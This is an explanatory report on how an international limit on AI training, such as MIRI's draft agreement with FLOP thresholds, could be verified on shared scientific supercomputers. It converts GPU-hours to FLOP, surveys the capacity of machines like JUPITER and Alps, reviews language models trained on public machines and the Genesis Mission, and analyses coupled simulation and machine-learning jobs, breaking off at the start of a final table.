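# Telling frontier AI training apart from scientific computing on shared supercomputers

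## What shared supercomputers run, and why an agreement on AI would reach them

A supercomputer is thousands of separate computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network so they can work on one problem together. In most recent machines, each node contains several accelerators, chips that do many arithmetic operations in parallel. Nearly all of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip on which AI companies train large language models. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has 10,624 nodes with six GPUs each, or 63,744 GPUs, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's yearly report, *Science 2025* (2025). Frontier, in Tennessee, has about 9,400 nodes with four GPUs each. *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer*, from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, lists modelling, simulation and AI together as the work Frontier is for.

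Many research groups share a supercomputer. Each group applies for an allocation, which is an award of accelerator-hours. One accelerator-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. Allocations can be large. For example, the team of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, has used 1.5 million GPU-hours since 2021 at NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre in California. Researchers with an allocation then submit jobs. Each job is one run of a program, with an owner, a project, a size and a time limit. A program called the scheduler queues the jobs and starts each one when enough nodes are free, so a large machine may run hundreds of unrelated jobs at once.

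*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) reports 7,088,836 jobs from 1,611 users on one shared system during the measurement period, counting each task in an array (a single submission that starts many variants of the same program) as a job. Together the jobs used 724,120 GPU-hours. AI coding agents, working through researchers' accounts, submitted a substantial share of the jobs. A job's record therefore names an account, whose holder may not have written the program. The paper had to infer which jobs came from agents by watching processes on the nodes where users log in.

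### The mix of work

Centres usually publish their usage by scientific field. At the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, physics accounted for 35% of the 7.6 million node-hours that researchers used in 2025, chemistry and materials for 29%, Earth and environmental science for 19%, and computer science for 2%, according to the centre's *Finance & Resources Extract 2025*. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a similar pattern on a smaller university cluster, where 150 users submitted 7,399 jobs over ten days. Chemistry accounted for 38.2% of the reserved GPU time, chemical and biological engineering for 22.7%, and computer science for 4.9%.

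A chemist who trains a neural network on molecular data is counted under chemistry, so the computer science line does not measure AI's share. France also publishes a breakdown by method. GENCI, the French agency that provides national computing resources, allocated 80% of its accelerator-hours in 2025 to projects that use AI methods, according to its *2025, année charnière pour l'Intelligence artificielle au service de la science*. GENCI's *Annual Report* puts the share at 76% of hours consumed. In Finland, AI-related work made up over half of the LUMI supercomputer's use, according to LUMI (2025). Among the 154 people who answered LUMI's user survey (2025), AI users outnumbered physicists for the first time.

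These figures show that AI work is not rare on scientific supercomputers, though none of them is typical of all centres. France, for example, bought its Jean Zay supercomputer in 2019 as a "converged" machine, meant for both simulation and AI from the start. The figures may also overstate AI's share, because a project that "uses AI methods" may spend much of its time on something else.

### Simulation, training and inference

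Much of the traditional work is time-stepping simulation. A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells and stores values such as temperature, pressure and wind for each. The program uses the equations of physics to calculate what every cell will contain a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation from the new values. Molecular dynamics does the same with atoms. The program computes the force on each atom, moves it a tiny distance, and computes the forces again. Each step typically covers about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second). GENCI reports that DynaRepo, a French project that ran on Jean Zay, collected 1.1 milliseconds of simulated motion across 700 molecular systems, which is more than 500 billion steps at two femtoseconds each.

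Training a neural network is also a loop, but the loop changes something different. A network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In the forward pass, the program feeds in a batch of examples and computes the network's predictions. It compares these with the right answers to get an error. In the backward pass it works from the output back towards the input, and calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Then comes the weight update, which shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. A large training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times. Inference is the use of a finished network, and needs only the forward pass. (Reinforcement learning mixes the two, since the model generates attempts by inference and then learns from their scores.)

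Both kinds of loop suit the same hardware. In a simulation spread over many nodes, each node handles one region and exchanges border values with its neighbours at every step. In training, each accelerator commonly processes part of the batch, and all of them combine the weight changes they compute before the next cycle. In both cases, the accelerators need plenty of memory and a fast network, or they sit idle waiting for data.

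The usual measure of a training run's size is its total floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, and "one exaflop" is the usual shorthand for 10^18 FLOP per second. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text, with two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 7 billion weights that trains on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

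Operations also differ in precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. FP64 uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, while FP16 uses 16 bits and keeps about three. Many simulations use FP64 because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps, but training generally works with much lower precision. Chips also process lower-precision numbers faster. Aurora's listed peak is 2 exaflops in FP64, but a weather-forecasting network called AERIS sustained 10.21 exaflops on it in a mixture of lower precisions, according to ALCF.

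### The MIRI draft agreement

An international agreement to limit AI training has to define training, set a limit on how much is allowed, and specify which machines to monitor. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer treaty language for all three in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would do the monitoring.

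The MIRI definition of a training run is "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search and learning methods. It covers a model's first training and any later fine-tuning, and it explicitly includes large hyperparameter searches, in which researchers train many versions of a network to find the best settings. ALCF describes a cancer project of this sort, which trained thousands and tens of thousands of networks to predict how tumours respond to drugs. Under the MIRI definition, a verifier could count all of that training as one run.

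The draft then sets three limits. The last column of the table converts them into accelerator-hours on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, assuming each chip sustains 40% of its peak FP16 speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

| Limit | FLOP | Effect | Approximate H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | Training above it needs approval and monitoring | 7,000 |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 | Further training of an existing model above it is banned | 70,000 |
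| Strict Threshold | 10^24 | All training above it is banned | 700,000 |

Post-training here includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement, however different the new task. A run's FLOP count is the number of operations in the format used or the FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher, so nobody can halve a run's official size by switching to 8-bit numbers.

These limits are well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the threshold for the ban. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The draft deliberately sets the limits low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. As a result, they also cover runs of a size that a university group could plausibly want for a scientific model.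 Above the Monitored Threshold, such a group would have to report its code, data and estimated FLOP, and could use only techniques from an approved list, unless it came under a clause for specialised work.

The thresholds can also change, so anyone who writes an exemption for science around a particular FLOP figure should expect that figure to move. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If the coalition wanted to hold capability constant, five years at that rate would bring a limit of 10^24 down to about 4 × 10^21, below today's Monitored Threshold. The draft restricts research into better algorithms partly to avoid this, but it lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for thirty days.

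The draft agreement covers supercomputers through its definition of a covered chip cluster, which is any set of linked AI chips with more computing capacity, or more accelerator memory, than 16 H100s. Its examples range from single commercial AI servers to "every supercomputer". In 2025, 16 H100s cost roughly $500,000, and MIRI compares that much hardware to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Covered clusters must sit in declared facilities that the coalition can monitor, and a facility must shut down if its chips cannot pass verification.

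Those two words are too broad if taken literally, because some supercomputers have no accelerators, but they are close to accurate for the machines that do. Aurora has about 4,000 times as many GPUs as the limit allows H100s, though its GPUs are a different make. Even a single node can exceed the limit. Argonne also runs a small AI system called Minerva, which according to ALCF has eight nodes and 11.5 terabytes of accelerator memory, or about 1.4 terabytes per node, compared with the limit of 1.28 terabytes.

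The draft agreement covers scientific machines because it goes by capacity, whatever the owner bought the machine to do. Scher and colleagues argue that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they include hardware built for other purposes if someone could effectively repurpose it for AI. The cut-off, equivalent to 16 H100s, is meant to make a forbidden run on unmonitored hardware too slow to be worth trying. At 40% of peak, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. They would reach the Monitored Threshold in 18 days, though, so small clusters outside the system could still do training that should have had approval.

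No government has adopted or endorsed this text. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for it does not exist, and they propose building up to it in stages. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in the US Congress, but it has not become law. The bill would ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Their summary defines the banned systems by what they can do and gives no FLOP figure, so a supercomputing centre would have little idea which of its jobs were affected.

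### Two questions about a job

Under an agreement like the MIRI draft, with an exemption for science, the verifier (the foreign state or international body that checks compliance) would have to determine whether a job is AI training and, if so, whether that training is large and general enough to matter.

It is usually clear whether a job is AI training. A climate simulation works out the consequences of fixed equations and produces no trained network. Some jobs are harder to classify. To map underground rock, for example, seismologists simulate a wave going forward, run the calculation backward from the mismatch with their recordings, and update the map. This closely resembles the training loop described above, except that it updates a map of the rock instead of a network. Such a job still falls outside the MIRI definition because it optimises a physical model, not an AI's parameters.

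Knowing that a project uses AI, however, tells a verifier very little. A verifier who learned that 80% of a centre's accelerator-hours went to projects using AI, as in the French figure, would not know whether anything was wrong. Images and video are the most common type of data on the French machines, at 27%, followed by 3D data at 19%, as GENCI reports. Transformers, the design behind large language models, make up 12% of the AI methods in use.

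Even a transformer may not be a language model. When Jean Zay's H100s were new, GENCI gave ten projects very large amounts of time on them. One project trained AION-1, a model with more than 3 billion parameters for analysing astronomical observations. AION-1 first converts images and spectra into sequences of tokens, much as a language model does with text. Another project trained Lucie-7B, a French language model from the startup Linagora. Both models were trained on the same chips with much the same arithmetic, but only Lucie-7B is a step, if a small one, towards the general-purpose systems that the agreement is about.

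Size is easier to determine than generality, but a single job's record may not show it. Jobs have time limits, so a long training run saves its weights at intervals and continues in a new job. On 64 H100s, a run of 10^22 FLOP would take about four and a half days. With a one-day limit, it would be split into five consecutive jobs, none of which would cross the threshold alone. The verifier has to find the jobs that belong to the same run, possibly among millions of others, and add up their compute.

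A model trained with a large amount of compute is not necessarily dangerous. AERIS is a weather forecasting model, and at the speed it sustained on Aurora, a run passes 10^22 FLOP in about 16 minutes and 10^24 in a little over a day. The MIRI thresholds apply to any AI, under a definition that Scher and colleagues concede may be too broad, so a weather model is treated differently from a chatbot only if the exemption covers it.

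A job that uses little compute can also produce a powerful general model. Fine-tuning a powerful model with downloadable weights, for example, may take a tiny fraction of the FLOP used in its original training. To judge a fine-tuning job, the verifier needs to know which weights it started from and what data it used, and a count of operations shows neither.

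## How much AI training a public supercomputer can do, and has done

Supercomputing centres bill in accelerator-hours, but the MIRI draft sets its limits in FLOP, so applying those limits to a shared machine requires converting between the two. The arithmetic is easy, but the result can be off by a factor of two in ordinary cases, and for one French model it is off by a factor of more than eight.

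### From accelerator-hours to FLOP

The fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, called its utilisation, is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, one H100 does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so reaching the Monitored Threshold takes 7,000 H100-hours and reaching the Strict Threshold takes 700,000. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. According to outside estimates, the largest commercial runs had passed that size by 2025.

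Forty percent of peak speed is a mid-range assumption. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of language models trained on filtered data, reports 558 trillion operations per second on each H100, or 56% of peak. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports only 20% to 33% in the main phases of training on Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer. Part of the gap arises because Alps caps each chip's power too low for it to reach its nominal peak. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 500,000 H100-hours at 56% of peak and 1.4 million at 20%.

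The H100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers, so in principle the same run takes half the GPU-hours, or about 350,000 for 10^24 FLOP. The usual gain is smaller, because developers keep the steps most sensitive to rounding at higher precision. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8 bits and reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed. Scher and colleagues put that run at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, which is below the rate used in the 16-bit conversion.

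A limit written in accelerator-hours would still have to account for the most efficient training. At 56% utilisation and full 8-bit speed, 10^24 FLOP takes only about 250,000 H100-hours, so a project that stays under 700,000 hours could exceed the Strict Threshold.

Estimating compute from GPU-hours can also give too high a figure, and that error can be larger. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Lucie-7B, the French language model trained on Jean Zay, used 574,564 H100-hours and about 2.3 trillion tokens. By the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, training on that many tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP, which should have needed 68,000 H100-hours. Either the run averaged under 5% utilisation or many of the hours went on something other than the final run. A verifier who knew only the hours would have estimated 8 × 10^23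 FLOP, just below the ban's threshold.

The amount of computation in a GPU-hour also depends on the chip. LUMI, in Finland, uses AMD's MI250X, which peaks at about 383 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 2.6 hours on an MI250X match one H100-hour. Each MI250X also contains two separate GPU dies. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) used eight LUMI nodes with four MI250X chips each, and ran one process per die, 64 in total. A declaration of "GPU-hours" on such a machine is ambiguous by a factor of two unless it specifies whether "GPU" means a chip or a die.

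### What whole machines could do

The table below applies the conversion to several machines, assuming that every accelerator works on a single run at 40% of its 16-bit peak.

| Machine | Accelerators | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster | 300 H100 | 23 hours | 14 weeks | 27 years |
| Jean Zay, H100 partition | 1,456 H100 | 5 hours | 20 days | 5.5 years |
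| LUMI | 11,912 MI250X | 1.5 hours | 6 days | 21 months |
| Alps | 10,752 GH200 | 40 minutes | 2.7 days | 9 months |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 GH200 | 18 minutes | 29 hours | 4 months |
| El Capitan | about 44,500 MI300A | 10 minutes | 16 hours | 2 months |
| Large commercial site | 100,000 H100 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 1 month |

The GH200 combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation, so the table lists it at the H100's speed. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 6,000 nodes with four GH200s each. Jülich's slides in RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 11th Application Seminar* (2025) give its speed as more than 40 exaflops at 8-bit precision, while heise online's *Jupiter Booster* reports that Nvidia expects over 90 "AI exaflops". The higher figure relies on sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero, and counts the skipped operations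 as work done. Language-model training rarely uses sparsity. At 16 bits and without sparsity, the 24,000 chips have a combined peak of about 24 exaflops. Someone who used the 90-exaflop figure instead would conclude that JUPITER could reach 10^26 FLOP in one month.

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 45,000 AMD MI300A chips. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists 11,340,000 cores for the machine, and each chip counts as 252 cores (24 in the processor and 228 compute units in the GPU), which gives 45,000 chips, close to the usual figure of 44,500. AMD rates the MI300A at about 980 trillion 16-bit operations per second, nearly the same as an H100. El Capitan has the most training capacity of the public machines in the table, but also the least access for foreign inspectors, because it is used for nuclear weapons work.

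A verifier can't do the same check from a ranking alone. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that China's LineShine took first place in June 2026 at 2.198 exaflops, but the ranking measures FP64 speed. The ratio of FP64 to 16-bit speed differs between chip designs, so a verifier would also need to know which chips LineShine contains and how many.

One project rarely gets all of a shared supercomputer. In 2025, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) ran training for the first Apertus models on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GH200s in Alps, or 38%. For Apertus 1.5, the reservation grew from about 150 nodes to 600, out of 2,688. Halfway through, another workload needed all of Alps for about two weeks, and training had to continue on nights and weekends. With 38% of JUPITER, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten months, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about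 three days.

Commercial sites do not have that constraint. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, note that countries and cloud companies have announced data centres with 100,000 GPUs and power needs approaching a gigawatt. JUPITER draws about 16 megawatts, according to TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*. AI companies no longer publish how much compute they use to train their strongest models, but outside estimates put the largest runs of 2025 at several times 10^26 FLOP. A run that size would take all of JUPITER a year or more.

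The risk these machines pose therefore depends mostly on where an agreement sets its limit. Only a few public machines could exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and each would have to drop most of its scientific work for months, which thousands of researchers would notice. JUPITER could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a weekend, and a university cluster could do so in a term. Jean Zay's H100 partition supplies up to 12.75 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 18 runs of that size.

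Alps had the chips to train a large model but needed months of repairs before it could do so reliably, according to Coles and colleagues, who include engineers from CSCS, Nvidia and the machine's builder, HPE. A fault in the Linux kernel kept crashing nodes. A fault in Nvidia's compiler made full-scale jobs almost certain to fail on starting, though small tests ran normally. During preparation, converting the text into tokens slowed the shared file system for other users, and large-scale web crawling from the centre's network set off alarms at internet providers. No research group could have done all this without the centre's staff knowing. The same work would be easier now, because several of the fixes are in standard software that other centres also use.

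### Language models trained on public machines

Public supercomputers have trained general-purpose language models for years. The table lists the main examples, with training FLOP calculated using the six-FLOP rule. For mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, the calculation counts only the weights each token uses.

| Model | Machine | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Highest limit passed |
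|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 4 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| Poro (2024) | LUMI, Finland | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| Minerva-7B (2024) | Leonardo, Italy | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| EuroLLM-9B (2024) | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| Lucie-7B (2025) | Jean Zay | 7 billion | 2.3 trillion | 1 × 10^23 | Monitored |
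| ALIA-40B (2025) | MareNostrum 5 | 40 billion | 9.4 trillion | 2 × 10^24 | Strict |
| Apertus 8B (2025) | Alps, Switzerland | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Alps | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | Strict |
| Mula-7B-A1B (2026) | Aurora, US | 1 billion active | 4 trillion | 2 × 10^22 | Monitored |
| Mula-220B-A10B (2026) | Aurora | 10 billion active | 0.1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 | None |

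BLOOM was the first of these to attract wide attention. BigScience, an open collaboration of about a thousand researchers, trained it in 2022 using about 1.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, the H100's predecessor. BLOOM has more than twice as many weights as Apertus 70B but took about a seventeenth of the compute, because it trained on far less text, so the number of weights alone is a poor guide to whether a run breaks a limit.

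ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS trained Apertus 70B, the largest run in the table. Their technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly above the rule's estimate of 6.3 × 10^24. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures, downtime or time spent loading weights. The standard conversion gives 4.7 million, so it works fairly well for a well-run project.

That is nearly seven times the Strict Threshold and about twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. But Apertus was never a frontier model. Xu and colleagues write that fully open models, which publish their data and code as well as their weights, still trail models that publish only weights. They also say that the main defence against misuse of Apertus is its limited capability, since anyone can retrain the published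 weights to remove its refusals. This is somewhat reassuring about public machines so far, but it would be less so if the same compute could train a more capable model, as the trend in algorithms suggests it will.

The Strict Threshold also covers some small commercial models. *ÜberWeb* (2026) estimates that training Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has only 8 billion weights but was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

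#### Apertus 1.5 and the problem of counting

In October 2026 the Swiss team released Apertus 1.5, which continues the training of both earlier models and adds images and audio. The smaller model trained on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on about 2 trillion. By the six-FLOP rule, this further training took 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller model and 8.4 × 10^23 for the larger. Both amounts are under the Strict Threshold, but if the MIRI draft had come into force between the two releases, both would have exceeded its limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model.

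A more careful count puts the larger model over the Strict Threshold as well. Xu and colleagues logged the speed of each training phase in both operations and tokens, and dividing the first by the second gives the operations per token. The result is somewhat above the rule's six per weight in the ordinary phases. It is more than three times the rule's figure in the last phase, because the model was being trained to handle inputs of 262,144 tokens and had to compare each token with many others. All the phases together total about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. An agreement with a threshold at 10^24 has to specify the counting method, or a centre and a verifier could disagree about this run in good faith.

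The logs also show that a scheduler handles such a run as many separate jobs. The longest phase of the larger model's training used 512 nodes for 463 hours, and appears as 65 segments because each new job opened a new one. On average, a segment contributed about 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP, just under the Monitored Threshold. Time limits, crashes and other users' reservations had split up the run, and the team was not trying to hide it.

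By contrast, an allocation overstates the compute used in a training run. The logged runs for both models used about 2 million GPU-hours, but the project received 9 million, which also had to cover tests, evaluation and later training stages. At the standard conversion rate, 9 million GPU-hours would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about nine times the compute used in the logged runs.

#### Aurora and the European machines

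Argonne has its own programme, AuroraGPT, to train language models for science on Aurora. A company has also trained general-purpose models on this public machine. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes Mula, a separate series trained by researchers at Intel, which made Aurora's GPUs. The largest Mula model has 220 billion weights, of which 10 billion are active for each token. It was trained on only 100 billion tokens, which leaves it below the Monitored Threshold. Training it on the full 4 trillion tokens used for a smaller Mula model would have taken about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

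The large Mula run was meant to test scaling. Efficiency stayed at around 90% as the team went from 384 GPU tiles (each Aurora GPU has two) to 12,288, which is still less than a tenth of the machine. A small job can therefore show that a team has the software for a much larger one, although a limit on FLOP gives a verifier no reason to look at the small job.

Most European language-model projects run on machines that the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU and national governments, buys and shares out. ALIA-40B, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, is the only European project in the table besides Apertus to cross the Strict Threshold, at roughly twice the limit. Most of the others used between 10^23 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP. These projects mainly aim to cover languages that commercial models handle badly, so a government might well regard them as cultural policy and would be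 reluctant to give them up.

Newer projects use several machines. *It's All Training* (2026), which trains language models on synthetic text, used MareNostrum 5 under a EuroHPC award titled "Powerful LLMs made in Europe" and also had allocations on Jean Zay. *MiniLingua* (2025), a small model for European languages, used LUMI, then moved to a university cluster called Triton for fine-tuning. A verifier at one centre would see only part of each project. The draft's thresholds apply to the whole run, wherever its parts took place, so adding up a run's compute may require records from several countries.

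Many language projects are too small for this to matter. The Finnish ModernBERT models, which analyse text rather than generate it, used eight of LUMI's 2,978 GPU nodes. At 40% utilisation, those eight nodes would take more than three weeks to reach even the Monitored Threshold.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest public programme of AI for science is now the US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department plans to connect its supercomputers, experimental facilities and datasets in one platform. Its *models team fact sheet* describes teams from all 17 of its national laboratories building a shared library of models and AI agents, with "co-design" by US industry as a core principle.

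Planned hardware would change the capacity table. In October 2025 the department, Nvidia and Oracle announced Solstice, a system of 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs for Argonne. A Blackwell chip has more than twice the H100's peak speed at 16 bits, so at 40% utilisation Solstice could do 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. The argument that a public machine would need months of obvious disruption to match a frontier run would no longer hold for a laboratory with a system that large.

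Companies are involved in the Genesis Mission at almost every level. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) lists 24 organisations that signed memorandums with the department, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that the programme's consortium had more than 340 members by July 2026, including 157 companies and 142 universities. In October, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia pledged $1 billion of that, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Much of the help is access to companies' own models and data centres, so some of the computing will leave no record at a national laboratory.

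The programme's first open model follows this pattern. Genesis-Science-1 is a language model that will carry out scientific computing work, and the Department of Energy is developing it with Arcee AI, an American startup. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee secures the compute, prepares the data and trains the model, while laboratory scientists supply materials, define tasks and check results. An exemption tied to the laboratories' own supercomputers might therefore not cover the training of the government's flagship scientific model. The exemption would matter more for later work, because the Department of Energy (2026) has invited teams to fine-tune the model for particular fields.

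Neither Arcee nor the department gives a FLOP figure for the model in these announcements, but Arcee's previous large model, Trinity Large, suggests the scale. It has 400 billion weights, with about 13 billion active for each token, and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A scientific model of the same size would be over the Strict Threshold before any fine-tuning.

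Genesis-Science-1 is broader than a protein or weather model. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes training environments where the model will modernise old code, use command-line tools, run simulations through a scheduler and recover when a tool fails. People will approve decisions about safety and resource use, and the tools will run in isolated environments. Still, a model that can do all this is a capable general programming agent. Its purpose is scientific, but most of its skills would transfer to other work, including AI research.

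Most Genesis projects are easier to classify. The awards in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) bring the first year's total to 297 projects. The newest include a digital twin of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and a system for running particle accelerators. The department describes nearly all of this as "Super Intelligence" (SI). Treaty drafters cannot use that term to identify the systems that MIRI wants to ban, because an American official could truthfully declare an RNA model to be a superintelligence project.

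The laboratories will also use commercial models they did not train. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Reflection AI, a startup that develops models with downloadable weights, will be the AI model provider at the national laboratories. The draft's training limits would apply to fine-tuning such a model but not to running it.

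## Scientific AI models and simulations joined to machine learning

Much of the AI on scientific machines is unrelated to language. Some of it runs inside a simulation or beside one in the same job. In such a job, called a coupled workflow, the simulation and the machine learning pass data to each other. The draft's limits apply only to training, so a verifier has to find out where in the workflow training happens and how much of the job it takes up.

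### A network inside the simulation

The cells of a global climate model are often a hundred kilometres wide, far larger than a cloud. Traditional models therefore represent clouds with approximate formulas that scientists tune by hand. Google's NeuralGCM, described in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023), replaces those formulas with a neural network.

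A NeuralGCM forecast starts from the observed state of the atmosphere. A conventional solver calculates the large-scale movement of the air. A neural network then predicts how clouds, radiation and rain will change each vertical column of air. The program combines both results, moves the whole atmosphere forward one step and repeats. Running the network takes about 1.5 times as much computation as a step of the solver, so the program typically reuses each prediction for 30 simulated minutes.

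The weights stay fixed throughout, so the forecast is inference and falls outside the draft's limits. The training happened earlier and, for most networks of this kind, used very little compute. *CondensNet* (2025) reports that its climate component, which has 1.7 million weights, took 40 GPU-hours to train. Even on H100s at the usual 40% of peak, that would be under 1% of the Monitored Threshold. The training may also leave no trace at the centre that runs the simulation. *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes a network for storm convection that took 77 hours to train on one CPU node at MIT. Its weights were then saved to a file and built into a US climate model at another centre.

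AI software running beside a simulation is weak evidence of training, because it may only be running inference. In *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025), the climate model and the network are separate programs. At every time step, the model sends the state of the air to a Python script, which runs inference and returns rates of heating and moistening.

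NeuralGCM's training is harder to classify because Kochkov and colleagues trained the network and the solver together. The program made forecasts, at first for six hours and later for up to five days, compared them with weather records, and ran the backward pass through hundreds of simulation steps. The largest version has only 31 million weights but took three weeks to train on 256 of Google's TPU v4 chips. At 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak, that is about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, five times the Monitored Threshold. The real figure is probably lower, because a fluid solver rarely reaches 40% of peak on such chips. But a verifier could not simply exclude the solver's operations, because the backward pass goes through its equations as well as the network.

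### A network that trains while the simulation runs

Some simulations produce data too fast to store. *The Artificial Scientist* (Kelling, Bolea and colleagues, 2025) reports that a plasma simulation on a quarter of Frontier would generate about a petabyte at every time step. The team trained a neural network on the data as it was produced, then discarded the data.

After each time step, the simulation sends the particles' positions, momenta and emitted radiation to a training program in the same job. The training program keeps the newest samples in one small buffer and a random selection of older ones in another. It draws each batch from both, because a network trained only on the latest data tends to lose what it learned earlier. It may train on dozens of batches before it receives data from the next time step, and the simulation can wait if necessary. On every node, the team used four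 GPU dies for the simulation and four for training.

The same group later connected many simulations to one network. In *The Recycler*, Rao, Berrill and colleagues (2026) simulated a laser pulse accelerating electrons through a plasma, with up to 256 simulations running at once on Frontier. Each simulation used four nodes and sent data to one GPU die in the training program. When a simulation finished, a supervising program started another on the same nodes with different laser settings. The network learned to fill in hidden parts of the electric and magnetic fields, and the team could then use what it had learned to predict the electrons' energy.

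The team had planned to submit the simulations and the training as separate jobs. But Frontier does not allow fast direct data transfers between jobs, and its scheduler cannot guarantee that two jobs will start together, so the team ran everything as a single job with a five-hour limit. At full size, the job used 1,056 nodes, with 1,024 running simulations and 32 training the network. Training took 3% of the accelerator time, compared with half in the earlier project, though the two projects have much the same scientific purpose.

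#### Counting the FLOP in one job

The number of operations depends on whether the count covers the whole job or only the training nodes. Each Frontier node has four MI250X chips, so running the job for the full five hours would take 21,120 chip-hours. At 40% of 16-bit peak, the conversion used for language models, the whole job would be 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, just over the Monitored Threshold. The training nodes alone would account for 3% of that, or 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

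Both figures are too high, because neither part of the job uses its chips as fully as language-model training would. The network's layer sizes imply roughly 30 million weights. Each training cycle took about a quarter of a second in single-node tests, and efficiency fell to 31% in the largest run. This suggests about 0.8 seconds per cycle, or 22,000 cycles in five hours. Each cycle processed 8,192 samples of 512 tokens, where a token is a small block of plasma. The six-FLOP rule then gives a training total of about 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

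The estimate for the simulations is cruder. Plasma codes spend much of their time moving data, so each simulating chip might sustain only 5% of its 32-bit peak of 48 trillion operations per second. The simulations would then use 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, and training would account for about a tenth of the job's total. At 2% of peak, training's share would be about a fifth.

| What the rule counts | FLOP | Over the Monitored Threshold? |
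|---|---|---|
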